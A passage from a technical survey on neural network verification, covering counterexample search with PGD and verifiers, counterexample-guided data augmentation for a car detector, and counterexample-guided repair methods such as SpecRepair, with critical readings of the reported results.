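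The table compares its counterexamples with those of α,β-CROWN, the winner, using results reported by Ladner and colleagues. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that output collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. The other three benchmarks contain image classifiers.

| Benchmark | Queries | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Undecided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 38 | 47 | 0 |
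| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 180 | 126 | 127 | 28 |
| Certified training (CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet) | 60 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

On the image classifiers, SuperSimple found 170 counterexamples and the winner 171. On ACAS Xu, it found nine fewer than the winner, a gap of about a fifth of the total. The likely reason is that these networks have only five inputs, which gives the search too few directions to move in. Engstrom and colleagues suspected the same problem for rotations and shifts.

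PGD may miss more counterexamples on images than the near-tie suggests. The winner left 90 of the 440 image queries undecided, and some of those may have counterexamples that both tools missed. Several competitors also run an attack before they attempt a proof, so their counterexamples are not independent of PGD. In addition, the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately kept some images with known adversarial examples. If an attack had found those examples, another attack would probably find them too.

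In a larger measurement, the proposer of the certified-training benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on six networks behind it, using 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the share of images proved robust and that share plus the share left undecided.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy at most |
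|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

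At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the verifier's results rule out all but a few undiscovered errors in the two networks. At 2/255, they don't show which network is more robust, because the wide one has a smaller share of inputs proved robust but a higher upper limit on the share that could be robust.

All six networks used certified training, which makes proofs easier. PGD-trained networks are still harder to verify. For a benchmark of vision transformers trained mainly with PGD, the α,β-CROWN team reduced the models to two or three layers so that verification might succeed. These models' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 60%. For larger PGD-trained classifiers, developers usually have to rely on attacks.

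## Augmenting a car detector's training set with its own failures

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, retrained a car detector on pictures it had got wrong. They found those pictures without a solver, by sampling scene settings at random or by other rules, generating a picture from each sample and running the detector on it. The experiment is evidence about whether a network's failures make better training images than other pictures do, but not about complete search, because sampling can't prove that no failures remain.

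### From fourteen numbers to a labelled picture

The settings form what Dreossi and colleagues call a modification space. It has 14 dimensions: one for the road background, three for the models of up to three cars, six for the cars' positions, and four for the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Each position has two coordinates, $x$ across the road and $z$ for the distance from the camera.

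An image generator turns a point in this space into a picture by pasting cars onto a road. Its library holds 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. For each background, a person marks the area where cars may stand and gives the size of a car at the near and far edges. The generator calculates the sizes in between.

The generator places each car, so the correct bounding box (the rectangle around the car) is already known and nobody has to label the pictures by hand. The generator's settings describe a failure in the same readable terms as parameters recovered from a solver's solution, but they exist before the picture is made.

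The detector was SqueezeDet, a convolutional network for autonomous driving that outputs a box for each car it finds. A predicted box $A$ counts as correct if it overlaps a true box $B$ well enough:

$$\frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)} > 0.5 .$$

A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5 and counts as incorrect. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars detected. A picture counts as a failure if either is below 0.75. Each picture has at most three cars, so missing one always makes it a failure. A single false box does too, unless the picture has three cars and the detector finds them all, which gives a precision of exactly 0.75.

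### Error tables

Each failure adds a row to an error table, which records the settings and descriptions such as the car's colour or the type of road. Analysis of this table directs further sampling. As an invented example, suppose the table contains five one-car failures, and the sampler draws $x$ and $z$ from 0 to 1 and brightness from 0.6 to 1.4.

| Background | Car | $x$ | $z$ | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
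| Forest | White van | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Forest | White van | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Tunnel | Red coupé | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Forest | White van | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Bridge | White van | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Backgrounds and car models have no natural order, so the analysis counts which combinations of them occur most often. A white van in a forest accounts for three of the five failures. The numerical columns show that the failures lie almost anywhere across the road, but all are far from the camera and in bright pictures. The next round could therefore fix the forest and the van, draw $z$ from 0.7 to 0.9 and brightness from 1.2 to 1.4, and let $x$ vary freely. If every background and car model is equally likely, uniform sampling would produce such a scene about once in 25,000 one-car pictures.

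For the numerical columns, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures vary most. In the invented table, the weights in this direction, ignoring signs, are 0.98 for $x$, 0.18 for $z$ and 0.04 for brightness. $x$ has the largest weight but matters least, because the detector fails whatever the value of $x$.

Dreossi and colleagues give this explanation too, but then treat the largest weight in their data, 0.74 for the first car's $x$ position, as a sign of weakness. In a later experiment, $x$ again had the largest weight, and they concluded that the detector was more sensitive to changes in the image than to the cars' positions. The weights alone can't show what the detector is sensitive to, because a setting drawn from a wider range also varies more. Finding out requires comparing the failures with all the pictures the sampler drew.

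The same problem affects their best-known finding, that the detector "does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". This combination, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared in 13 of 500 failures. Nobody can tell whether it was unusually hard without knowing how often it appeared among the successes. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues later derived compact rules automatically for scenes in which a detector succeeds or fails more often (*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, 2019).

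The error table did work as a guide for sampling. Restricting the sampler to settings based on the table produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling.

### Four samplers and standard augmentation

Dreossi and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 randomly generated pictures. On 750 others, its precision was 98.47% and its recall 98.43%. They then searched for failures with four samplers:

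- Uniform random sampling gives every setting an equal chance.
- Halton sampling follows a fixed sequence that fills the space more evenly than random draws.
- Spaced random sampling requires any two failures to be at least 0.5 apart, where a different background or car model counts as 1 and the numerical settings add their ordinary distance. The rule therefore excludes only near-copies with the same background and cars.
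- Cross-entropy sampling keeps adjusting the distribution it draws from, using the results of earlier draws.

Each sampler supplied 1,500 failures. Half were added to the original training set, and the other half formed a test set. For comparison, standard augmentation randomly cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original training pictures. The table averages the published results over five test sets, one from each sampler and one mixed. Each published result is an average over five experiments.

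| Added to the training set | Precision on failures | Recall on failures | Seconds to find a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0% | 71.7% | – |
| Standard augmentation | 64.9% | 76.2% | – |
| Failures, uniform random | 74.5% | 86.3% | 30 |
| Failures, Halton | 76.1% | 85.0% | 92 |
| Failures, spaced random | 75.0% | 86.0% | 55 |
| Failures, cross-entropy | 76.1% | 77.9% | not reported |

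Failures from any sampler helped more than standard augmentation, although cross-entropy's advantage in recall was small. Dreossi and colleagues favour Halton sampling and put its average gain in recall at 14.57 percentage points, but their detailed results give 13.3. With that correction, Halton, uniform random and spaced random sampling are within two points of each other on both measures. Uniform random sampling took a third of the time Halton did, so it looks like the better choice here. (The times are hard to reconcile with another experiment, in which Halton found 287 failures in 10,000 tries, nearly three times as many as uniform sampling.)

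Cross-entropy sampling found the pictures that were hardest for the detectors. On the cross-entropy test set, the original detector had a precision of 37% and a recall of 49%, and no retrained detector exceeded 61% precision or 72% recall. The failures found by this method may have been too similar to one another to help the detector much with other scenes.

### Repeated rounds

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the loop with uniform random sampling. In each round they added failures equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set, kept the best of the four resulting detectors, and searched for its failures. The table gives the precision and then the recall of each detector they kept.

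| Detector | Ordinary pictures | Failures of the original | Failures after round 1 | Failures after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | – |
| After round 2 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After round 3 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

Performance on ordinary pictures rose in every round. But each improved detector still had many failures of its own, and the third round reversed some of the earlier gains on the first two failure sets.

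Finding failures took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance. The increase suggests that failures were becoming rarer under uniform sampling, but rare failures can still cluster in scenes that matter on a real road.

The results also varied a lot with the number of added pictures, with no clear trend. In round 3, precision on the newest failures was 75.8%, 87.9%, 77.0% and 79.0% for the four sizes, from smallest to largest. The kept detectors were chosen as the best of four on the test sets, so their results there probably make them look somewhat better than they are.

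In round 1, adding 255 failures worked slightly better than adding 750. This weakens another claim in the paper, that error tables make small training sets more effective. A detector retrained on 250 pictures chosen with the error table reached 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed test set, about the same as with 750 failures from uniform sampling, but 250 failures from uniform sampling might have done just as well.

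### Does choosing failures help?

The original detector scores low on the failure sets partly because they contain only pictures it got wrong. A second detector trained on the same 1,500 pictures from different starting weights would probably make somewhat different mistakes and score higher. Comparing the retrained detectors with each other avoids this problem. The detector retrained with failures from uniform sampling scored about 10 points higher in both precision and recall than the one retrained with standard augmentation.

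That gap still combines two effects. The failures were new scenes, with new combinations of cars, positions and backgrounds, while standard augmentation only altered old scenes. It also used some of its pictures for crops that the test sets didn't contain. The missing control is a detector retrained on 750 new random pictures, whether or not the original detector got them wrong. "Uniform random" in the results table isn't this control, because Dreossi and colleagues kept only the failures.

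A control batch of 750 random pictures would contain about 8 failures at the rate of 103 per 10,000 tries. The detector's recall on ordinary pictures suggests a higher rate. If failures among those pictures miss as many cars as failures in the uniform test set, about 6% of pictures fail, or 46 of the 750. Either count is low enough that the control would differ clearly from the batch of failures.

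At the lower rate, collecting 750 failures requires generating and testing about 73,000 pictures. All of them come with correct labels, so a developer could train on the full set. Training only on the failures takes less computing time, but it doesn't reduce the number of pictures to generate. Worst-of-ten training also discards most of the pictures it generates, but it repeats the selection at each training step.

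Fremont et al. (2020) come closer to the missing control in *Scenic*. Scenic is a language for describing a kind of scene, such as "one car close to the camera", so that a program can generate random examples of it. They started from one picture in which SqueezeDet had mistaken a single car for three, and varied its features separately. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision from 33% to 80%, while changing the background raised it only to 51%. Unlike an error table, this also records the variations that the detector got right. Further tests suggested that closeness to the camera was a cause.

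They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training pictures and retrained the detector. The experiment already appears in *Scenic* (2018).

| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Crops, flips and blurs of the failed picture | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Any car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close car at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The first row is a fair control because the 400 pictures replaced in the other rows were random one-car scenes from the same generator. Pictures from the weak region raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by about 1. Altered copies of the single failure lowered precision. It seems better to treat a failure as a clue to a wider weakness than to train on close copies of it. However, Fremont et al. do not report variation between runs for this experiment, and people chose the weak region.

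Two later experiments tested their networks on real photographs, with conflicting results. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained ImageNet classifiers only on generated images. Whenever accuracy stopped improving, they steered the image generator towards pictures that left the classifier uncertain between classes. With only a tenth as many images, their classifier was more accurate than one trained on 13 million generated without this feedback. This supports choosing difficult images, but an uncertain classifier can still be right, so the chosen images weren't necessarily failures.

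Félix, Dehban and Ventura included the random control in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026). They trained a newer detector, YOLOv7, on 200 real pictures from each of six data sets and added 50, 100 or 200 pictures in which a generative model had redrawn an object. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Choosing the objects at random raised the score by 0.029 on average. Favouring sizes, shapes and positions that were rare in the training set raised it by 0.024. When they also favoured the classes on which the detector did badly, the gain fell to 0.010.

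The ranking is uncertain because repeated runs differed widely, on one data set by far more than any of these gains. The feedback was also about whole classes, so the results don't directly show how useful individual failures are. Still, they don't support the idea that aiming new pictures at a detector's weaknesses works better than choosing them at random.

### From generated pictures to real roads

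Dreossi and colleagues used generated pictures for training, testing and the search for failures, so that a difference between data sources couldn't explain the results. They left real road images to future work. The test pictures are therefore made from the same 35 backgrounds and 36 car models as the training set. The detector may have learned those particular cars and roads, or even visual traces of pasting, and the tests would not show this. The modification space also has no settings for pedestrians, rain or shadows, so the loop can't find failures that depend on them.

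The group later built the loop into a toolkit that can test a whole simulated vehicle (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). In one simulation, the network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange. The vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed. A real camera might record the cones and the car differently enough for the network to detect the cones.

One way to check a simulated failure is to look for real images of the same situation. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, built a search that compares a Scenic description with the labels of real driving images. Among 700 images from Boston, it found 58 matches for a pedestrian at an intersection, but 8 were wrong because of inaccurate labels. It found none for a car cutting in from the right. They did not run a detector on the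 matches. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, extended the method to video, so descriptions can include how vehicles move. If the search finds no match, the simulated failure remains unconfirmed, and the developer knows which scene to record next.

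## Verifiers and gradient attacks in a repair loop

A loop that uses a verifier can end with a proof, unlike the sampling loop of Dreossi and colleagues. The developer finds an input that violates a property, changes the weights to remove the violation while preserving the network's performance, and runs the verifier again. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no violations remain. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study this procedure, called counterexample-guided repair, in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. Kouvaros and Lomuscio went through the loop once, Bastani and colleagues went through it at most twice, and neither group finished with a proof.

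### Repair as an optimisation problem

Let $J(\theta)$ measure how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does its ordinary task, for example by its training loss. Let $s_\theta(x)$ be the smallest lead of the correct class over any other class on image $x$, so that a negative value means a misclassification. Repair then asks for

$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_\theta(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every allowed image } x .$$

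Each of the infinitely many allowed images adds a constraint, so the loop enforces the constraint only on a finite list of counterexamples $x_1, \dots, x_N$. A removal step minimises $J$ while requiring $s_\theta(x_i) \ge 0$ for every image on the list. A verification step then searches all the allowed images for one with $s_\theta(x) < 0$ under the new weights, and adds any it finds to the list.

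If the loop ends, its final weights solve the full problem. They meet every constraint, and they minimise $J$ under a shorter list of constraints, so no other weights that meet every constraint can give a lower $J$. If the removal step finds only a local minimum, the result is also only a local minimum. Training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so in practice a developer gets a proof that the property holds, but no proof that performance is the best possible.

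### Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm

Retraining on a verifier's counterexamples goes back at least to Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from six joint angles. They trained it on 141 simulated examples with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The network counted as safe if no allowed joint angles produced an output outside chosen limits.

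The hidden neurons used the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which linear constraints can't express. NEVER, a verification tool, replaces the curve with a row of boxes of width $p$. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so a height of $p/4$ is enough for each box. When the solver finds a violation in this approximation, NEVER runs the real network on the same joint angles. If the real output is within the limits, the counterexample is spurious, and NEVER narrows the boxes and tries again.

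The network's estimated error was 0.024 metres, but NEVER, a verifier, found joint angles for which the output was more than 0.55 metres from zero. After 11 rounds, which took about 6 seconds, it proved that the output stays within ±0.575 metres.

To repair the network, Pulina and Tacchella added spurious counterexamples to the training set, and they report that this made the networks safer. The joint angles in these counterexamples are real inputs, and only the network's output was approximate, so a simulator can supply the correct position for them. This is consistent with the warning about false images of rotated digits, because in a rotation encoding the image itself can be false. A spurious counterexample would break the limits if the network were slightly less precise, so it probably lies near a real weak spot.

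### Penalties in SpecRepair

Adding a counterexample to the training set does not force the network to learn it. One image among 60,000 contributes a tiny part of the average loss, and training may leave it misclassified. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, add a penalty to the loss for each counterexample that still violates the property:

$$L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i \, \max\big(0,\, -s_\theta(x_i)\big) .$$

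Every weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1, so if the correct class trails by 0.5 on a counterexample, the initial penalty is 0.5. After each round of training, the tool doubles the weight of every counterexample that remains, so one that remains after ten rounds has a weight of 1,024. The penalty disappears once the correct class catches up, and from then on only the ordinary loss affects the network's weights.

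SpecRepair looks for counterexamples with a general-purpose optimiser that minimises $s_\theta(x)$ over the allowed inputs. It calls a verifier, ERAN, only when this search finds nothing. The optimiser could stop at the first negative value, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that continuing to the minimum led to more successful repairs.

They compared the tool with nRepair, which sends inputs that violate the specification to a modified copy of the network, and DL2, which builds logical constraints into the training loss. Each of the 100 repairs per data set had to make the network's classification of one image robust to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.

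| Network and accuracy before repair | Method | Successful repairs, of 100 | Median accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 97.8% | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% |
| MNIST, 97.8% | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% |
| MNIST, 97.8% | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 58.6% | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 58.6% | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% |

On MNIST, making one image provably robust with SpecRepair caused a median of about 180 more errors on the 10,000 test images. Repairing ten images together lowered the median accuracy to 93.1%, a large loss for guarantees about so few images.

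On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 11 points. The counterexample for a single image is very unlikely to have caused this. The repair also continues training on the original data, which the network had probably not finished learning. Giving another network the same extra training without counterexamples would have shown how much of the gain came from the counterexamples.

Other methods repair a network without retraining it. Goldberger and colleagues used a verifier to compute the new weights directly. Boetius and colleagues credit them with introducing a similar form of the loop in 2020. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested Goldberger's method, it ran out of time on every network from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. *NNrepair* (2021) keeps the constraint problem smaller by changing the weights of only one layer.

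### Any counterexample or the worst one

Boetius and colleagues distinguish two ways of running a verifier. An optimal verifier returns the most-violating counterexample, which is the input with the lowest value of $s_\theta$. An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds. VENUS is an early-exit verifier because its objective is constant. MIPVerify is an optimal verifier when it minimises the correct class's lead.

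An early-exit verifier can keep the loop running for ever, even on a model with one weight. Take the network

$$\text{net}_\theta(x) = \theta - x , \qquad x \in [0,1],$$

and require its output to be at least 0 for every $x$. The performance measure is $J(\theta) = |\theta|$, so the removal step picks the $\theta$ closest to 0 that fixes all the counterexamples found so far. The correct repair is $\theta = 1$, since any smaller value gives a negative output at $x = 1$.

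With no counterexamples yet, the loop starts at $\theta = 0$. Suppose the verifier returns

$$x_N = \frac12 - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

in step $N$. Each of these is a real counterexample because it is slightly larger than the current $\theta$. To remove it, the loop raises $\theta$ to exactly $x_N$, and the next counterexample is again slightly larger.

| Step | $\theta$ before | Counterexample | $\theta$ after |
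|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| 10 | 0.4091 | 0.4167 | 0.4167 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | 0.4902 |

All the counterexamples are below 1/2, so $\theta$ always stays below 1/2. The violations shrink from 1/6 in the first step to about 0.0001 in the hundredth. In the first step, an optimal verifier would return $x = 1$, where the output is −1. The removal step would then set $\theta = 1$, and the next verification would prove the property.

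### When the loop must end

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for some simple models, provided the verifier is optimal.

| Model | Inputs and property | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Inputs in a closed region with flat faces, linear property | Yes |
| Single ReLU neuron, linear classifier | Inputs in a box, linear property | Yes, if the verifier picks corners |
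| Neural network | Bounded inputs | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded inputs | No |
| Any of these, with an early-exit verifier | Any | No |

The proof for linear models uses the fact that a linear function reaches its lowest value over such a region at a corner, so every most-violating counterexample is one of finitely many points. The verifier must eventually return a corner that is already on the list. The removal step has fixed that corner, so the lowest value is no longer negative and the loop ends. A single ReLU neuron isn't linear, but its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases, so some corner of the box is again among the worst points. The number of corners can still be huge, with $2^{784}$ for a box around an MNIST digit.

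With unbounded inputs, the loop can chase its counterexamples to infinity. One of the examples in the paper has a single weight $\theta$ and requires

$$\max(0,\, \theta - x) + \max(0,\, -\theta) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every real } x .$$

Setting $\theta = -1$ meets this requirement everywhere. But the performance measure, $\max(0, -\theta)$, is lowest when $\theta$ is 0 or more, and for those values any $x \ge \theta$ is a counterexample. Each removal step moves $\theta$ at least 1 above the last counterexample, and the verifier then finds another at or above the new $\theta$, so the loop moves ever farther from the solution.

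Robustness of an image classifier falls under the open case. The allowed images form a bounded set, so counterexamples can't diverge to infinity. But the argument about corners fails because the worst image can lie anywhere inside that set and can move whenever the weights change.

Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, require the correct class to lead by at least a fixed margin $\delta$ on every adversarial example used for repair. They prove that, with this margin, a suitable finite set of examples is enough to make the network robust around all the training images it classifies correctly, provided that some weights satisfy the constraints.

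Suppose the lead changes by at most $K$ per unit of pixel change for all the weights the loop may visit. After a removal step, the network is right on every image within $\delta/K$ of a listed one. The next counterexample must therefore be more than $\delta/K$ from every listed image, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many points that far apart. So the loop ends even with an early-exit verifier, unless a removal step fails. In the example with $\theta - x$, a margin of 0.0001 limits the loop to 10,000 counterexamples.

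For images, the limit is too large to be useful. With the same margin, $K = 78.4$, and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, it allows roughly 47,000 positions along each of 784 axes. The argument rules out an endless loop, but it doesn't explain why real repairs finish after a manageable number of steps.

### Fixing a line directly

The result for linear regression also led Boetius and colleagues to a method that needs no loop. They tested it on models for looking up numbers in a database. Each model is a straight line that predicts a number's position in a sorted list. Each property requires the model's error to stay within a limit for every number in a given range, and two constraints, one at each end of the range, are enough to guarantee this. A quadratic program, which minimises a squared error under linear constraints, can then find the best line that satisfies every property.

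| Method | Models within 100 positions | Models within 150 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros: add counterexamples to the data and refit | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair: penalise counterexamples | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |

The quadratic program succeeds whenever a solution exists, so 28% of the models could not meet the stricter limit with any line. Adding counterexamples to the data worked for fewer than half of the remaining models, probably because each model fits about 19,000 numbers and a few extra points barely move the line. Ouroboros had at most five rounds and SpecRepair two, and more rounds might have helped. The comparison still suggests that if a property must hold, the training method should enforce it, because extra data may not be enough.

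### Optimal and early-exit verifiers in practice

Boetius and colleagues also compared the two kinds of verifier on neural networks. They modified ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst one, and used SpecRepair's penalties to remove counterexamples. Each MNIST repair had to make a small convolutional network robust to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel in 25 training images. The ACAS Xu repairs concerned one safety property, that "clear of conflict" must not be the least recommended advice when another aircraft is distant and slow. The other networks either predicted whether two particles collide or located numbers in a database.

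The table gives counts calculated from the percentages in the paper and conference slides of Boetius and colleagues. Times within 30 seconds of each other count as equal.

| | MNIST | ACAS Xu | Particles | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs attempted | 50 | 34 | 100 | 50 |
| Less time with optimal | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Less time with early-exit | 43 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| Fewer steps with optimal | 28 | 27 | 56 | 0 |
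| Fewer steps with early-exit | 10 | 6 | 28 | 0 |
| Successful with optimal | 48 | 28 | 90 | 46 |
| Successful with early-exit | 50 | 34 | 90 | 46 |

The optimal verifier, which finds the worst counterexample, usually needed fewer repair steps, but its searches took so long that the early-exit verifier finished sooner in almost every MNIST and ACAS Xu repair. On ACAS Xu, the optimal verifier hit the three-hour limit six times, probably in the same six cases where the early-exit verifier appears to have needed fewer steps. If so, the optimal verifier never needed more steps when both repairs finished.

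No repair showed signs of an endless loop with either verifier. Repairs failed because they hit the time limit or because a removal step could not fix all the counterexamples. The removal steps used a margin of 0.0001, which is one reason the non-termination example doesn't apply directly to these runs.

The choice of counterexample hardly affected test accuracy. On MNIST, the median after repair was 97.4% with the optimal verifier and 97.5% with the early-exit one, compared with about 97% before. On the particle network, the medians were 89.8% and 90.2%. The MNIST medians are higher than the 96.0% that SpecRepair's earlier MNIST repairs reached, but the network was different, and the penalties started at 1/16 instead of 1. Boetius and colleagues recommend tuning that starting weight if a repair lowers accuracy too much.

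For ACAS Xu, where the training data are not public, accuracy means agreement with the original network's advice. Median agreement was 99.6% with both verifiers. However, one network repaired with counterexamples from SpecRepair's optimiser met the safety property but agreed with the original only 14.5% of the time, as in the earlier SpecRepair experiments. Repair with the early-exit verifier kept 99.5% agreement for the same network, although both repairs changed the scores by about the same small amount on average. Many of the original scores were probably nearly tied, so a small shift was enough to change the advice. A developer should therefore check the accuracy of each repaired network, since a proof covers only the safety property.

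The MNIST experiments compare ways of running the repair loop on groups of 25 images. They don't measure a repaired network's robustness on images outside each group. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications this small have no practical relevance and chose them to make many repairs possible.

### Starting with a gradient attack

On MNIST, the repair loop ran faster when Boetius and colleagues searched for counterexamples with BIM, a gradient attack, and called the early-exit verifier only when BIM found nothing more. BIM, run from ten random starts, found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier. It sometimes also found larger violations, because it searches for the largest violation, whereas the early-exit verifier stops at any violation. BIM could therefore save repair steps, as an optimal verifier does, with much less computation.

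Repair with BIM was fastest in 35 of the 50 MNIST cases, and repair with the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 13. Median accuracy with BIM was 97.4%, practically the same as with the verifiers. The verifier still had to provide the final proof, and it often found further counterexamples that required more repair steps.

On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples. This fits the gap left by SuperSimple's PGD search on the same family of networks, which have only five inputs. SpecRepair's optimiser found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, but the repair as a whole sped up by less. Its counterexamples sometimes led to more repair steps and sometimes slowed the final verifier calls.

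A verifier may itself begin with an attack to get the same saving, because one successful attack answers the query without the slow proof. On the PGD-trained convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues, exact search took 136 seconds per image, and PGD could find a counterexample for about 3% of the images. Assuming those images take the solver as long as the others, running PGD first saves time if it takes less than about 4 seconds per image. The saving is much larger early in a repair, when violations are common.

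SuperSimple and several of its competitors work in this order, as does the tool described in *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026). It runs FGSM and a repeated version of it, for up to 10 seconds by default, and returns any counterexample immediately. It computes bounds, using methods from α,β-CROWN, only if the attacks fail. On 512 MNIST images with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacks settled 40% of the queries, and the average time fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. This is a reduction of 82%, although *Veriphi* gives 85%.

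*Veriphi* is a preprint that grew out of a hackathon, and its numbers should be treated with caution. Skipping the proof for 40% of the images can't make a tool five times faster unless those images were by far the slowest or something else changed between the runs. More seriously, for the network with certified training, the share of MNIST images proved robust rises from 18% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 78% at $\varepsilon = 0.08$. A proof for the larger range also covers the smaller one, so the true share can't rise with $\varepsilon$, and differences between random samples of images can't explain a gap of 60 points. The paper illustrates the attack-first design but is weak evidence for how much time the design saves or how many images are robust.

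With an attack-first tool, a "verifier counterexample" may be an ordinary gradient-based adversarial example. If a developer retrains on the tool's output and compares the result with PGD training, both training sets may come mostly from gradient attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence about solvers. The counterexamples found in the proof phase are also unrepresentative, because each comes from a query on which the attack failed. On the networks of Tjeng and colleagues, such examples tended to lie close to the limit $\varepsilon$.

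A fair comparison of verifiers and gradient attacks requires either switching off the verifier's built-in attack or recording which phase produced each image. The MNIST experiments of Boetius and colleagues come closer to this, because they ran BIM as a separate tool and took the verifier's counterexamples from Gurobi's search. For repair alone, the origin of a counterexample matters less than whether the final proof is correct. Zhou and colleagues used hidden counterexamples to expose tools that gave false proofs.

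## Adding several verifier examples per labelled image

Counterexamples can also serve as extra training data when labelled images are scarce. In active learning, a network starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly selects others for a person to label, aiming for good accuracy with as few labels as possible. In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) used the verifier Marabou to find up to ten adversarial examples around each newly labelled image, and gave each example that image's label. They compared these with examples from FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. They scored the networks by accuracy on unperturbed images, so, unlike in the linear-program experiment, neither method was used to test the network it had helped to train.

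Reusing a label this way is an older idea. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, introduced DFAL, which selects the unlabelled images that need the smallest change to alter the network's prediction. DFAL finds that change with DeepFool, a gradient attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear around the current image and steps towards the nearest boundary. It then adds both the original and the changed image to the training set with the same label. Ducoffe and Precioso argue that this can't introduce wrong labels, since an adversarial example by definition shares the true label of its original, but this is only safe while the changes stay small.

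### Repeated queries around one image

Suppose the network gives an image $x$ the label $\hat y$. Marabou looks for an image that differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel and gets a higher score for another class than for $\hat y$. If it finds one whose first pixel is 0.5, the next query can contain the extra constraint

$$x_1 < 0.4999 \quad \text{or} \quad x_1 > 0.5001 ,$$

which rules out the same answer. Each new example adds another constraint of this kind. If a query finds nothing, Spiegelman and colleagues raise $\varepsilon$ slightly and try again, until they have ten examples or run out of time.

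This constraint, which they give as an illustration, does little to make the examples different. The excluded slice is 0.0002 wide, about a twentieth of one brightness level in a stored image. Marabou could return the same picture with its first pixel at 0.5001, then at 0.5002, and so on. Ten such examples would span less than a quarter of a level, so saving them as 8-bit images would leave at most two distinct pictures. The slice also excludes every image whose first pixel falls inside it, even if the other pixels are different.

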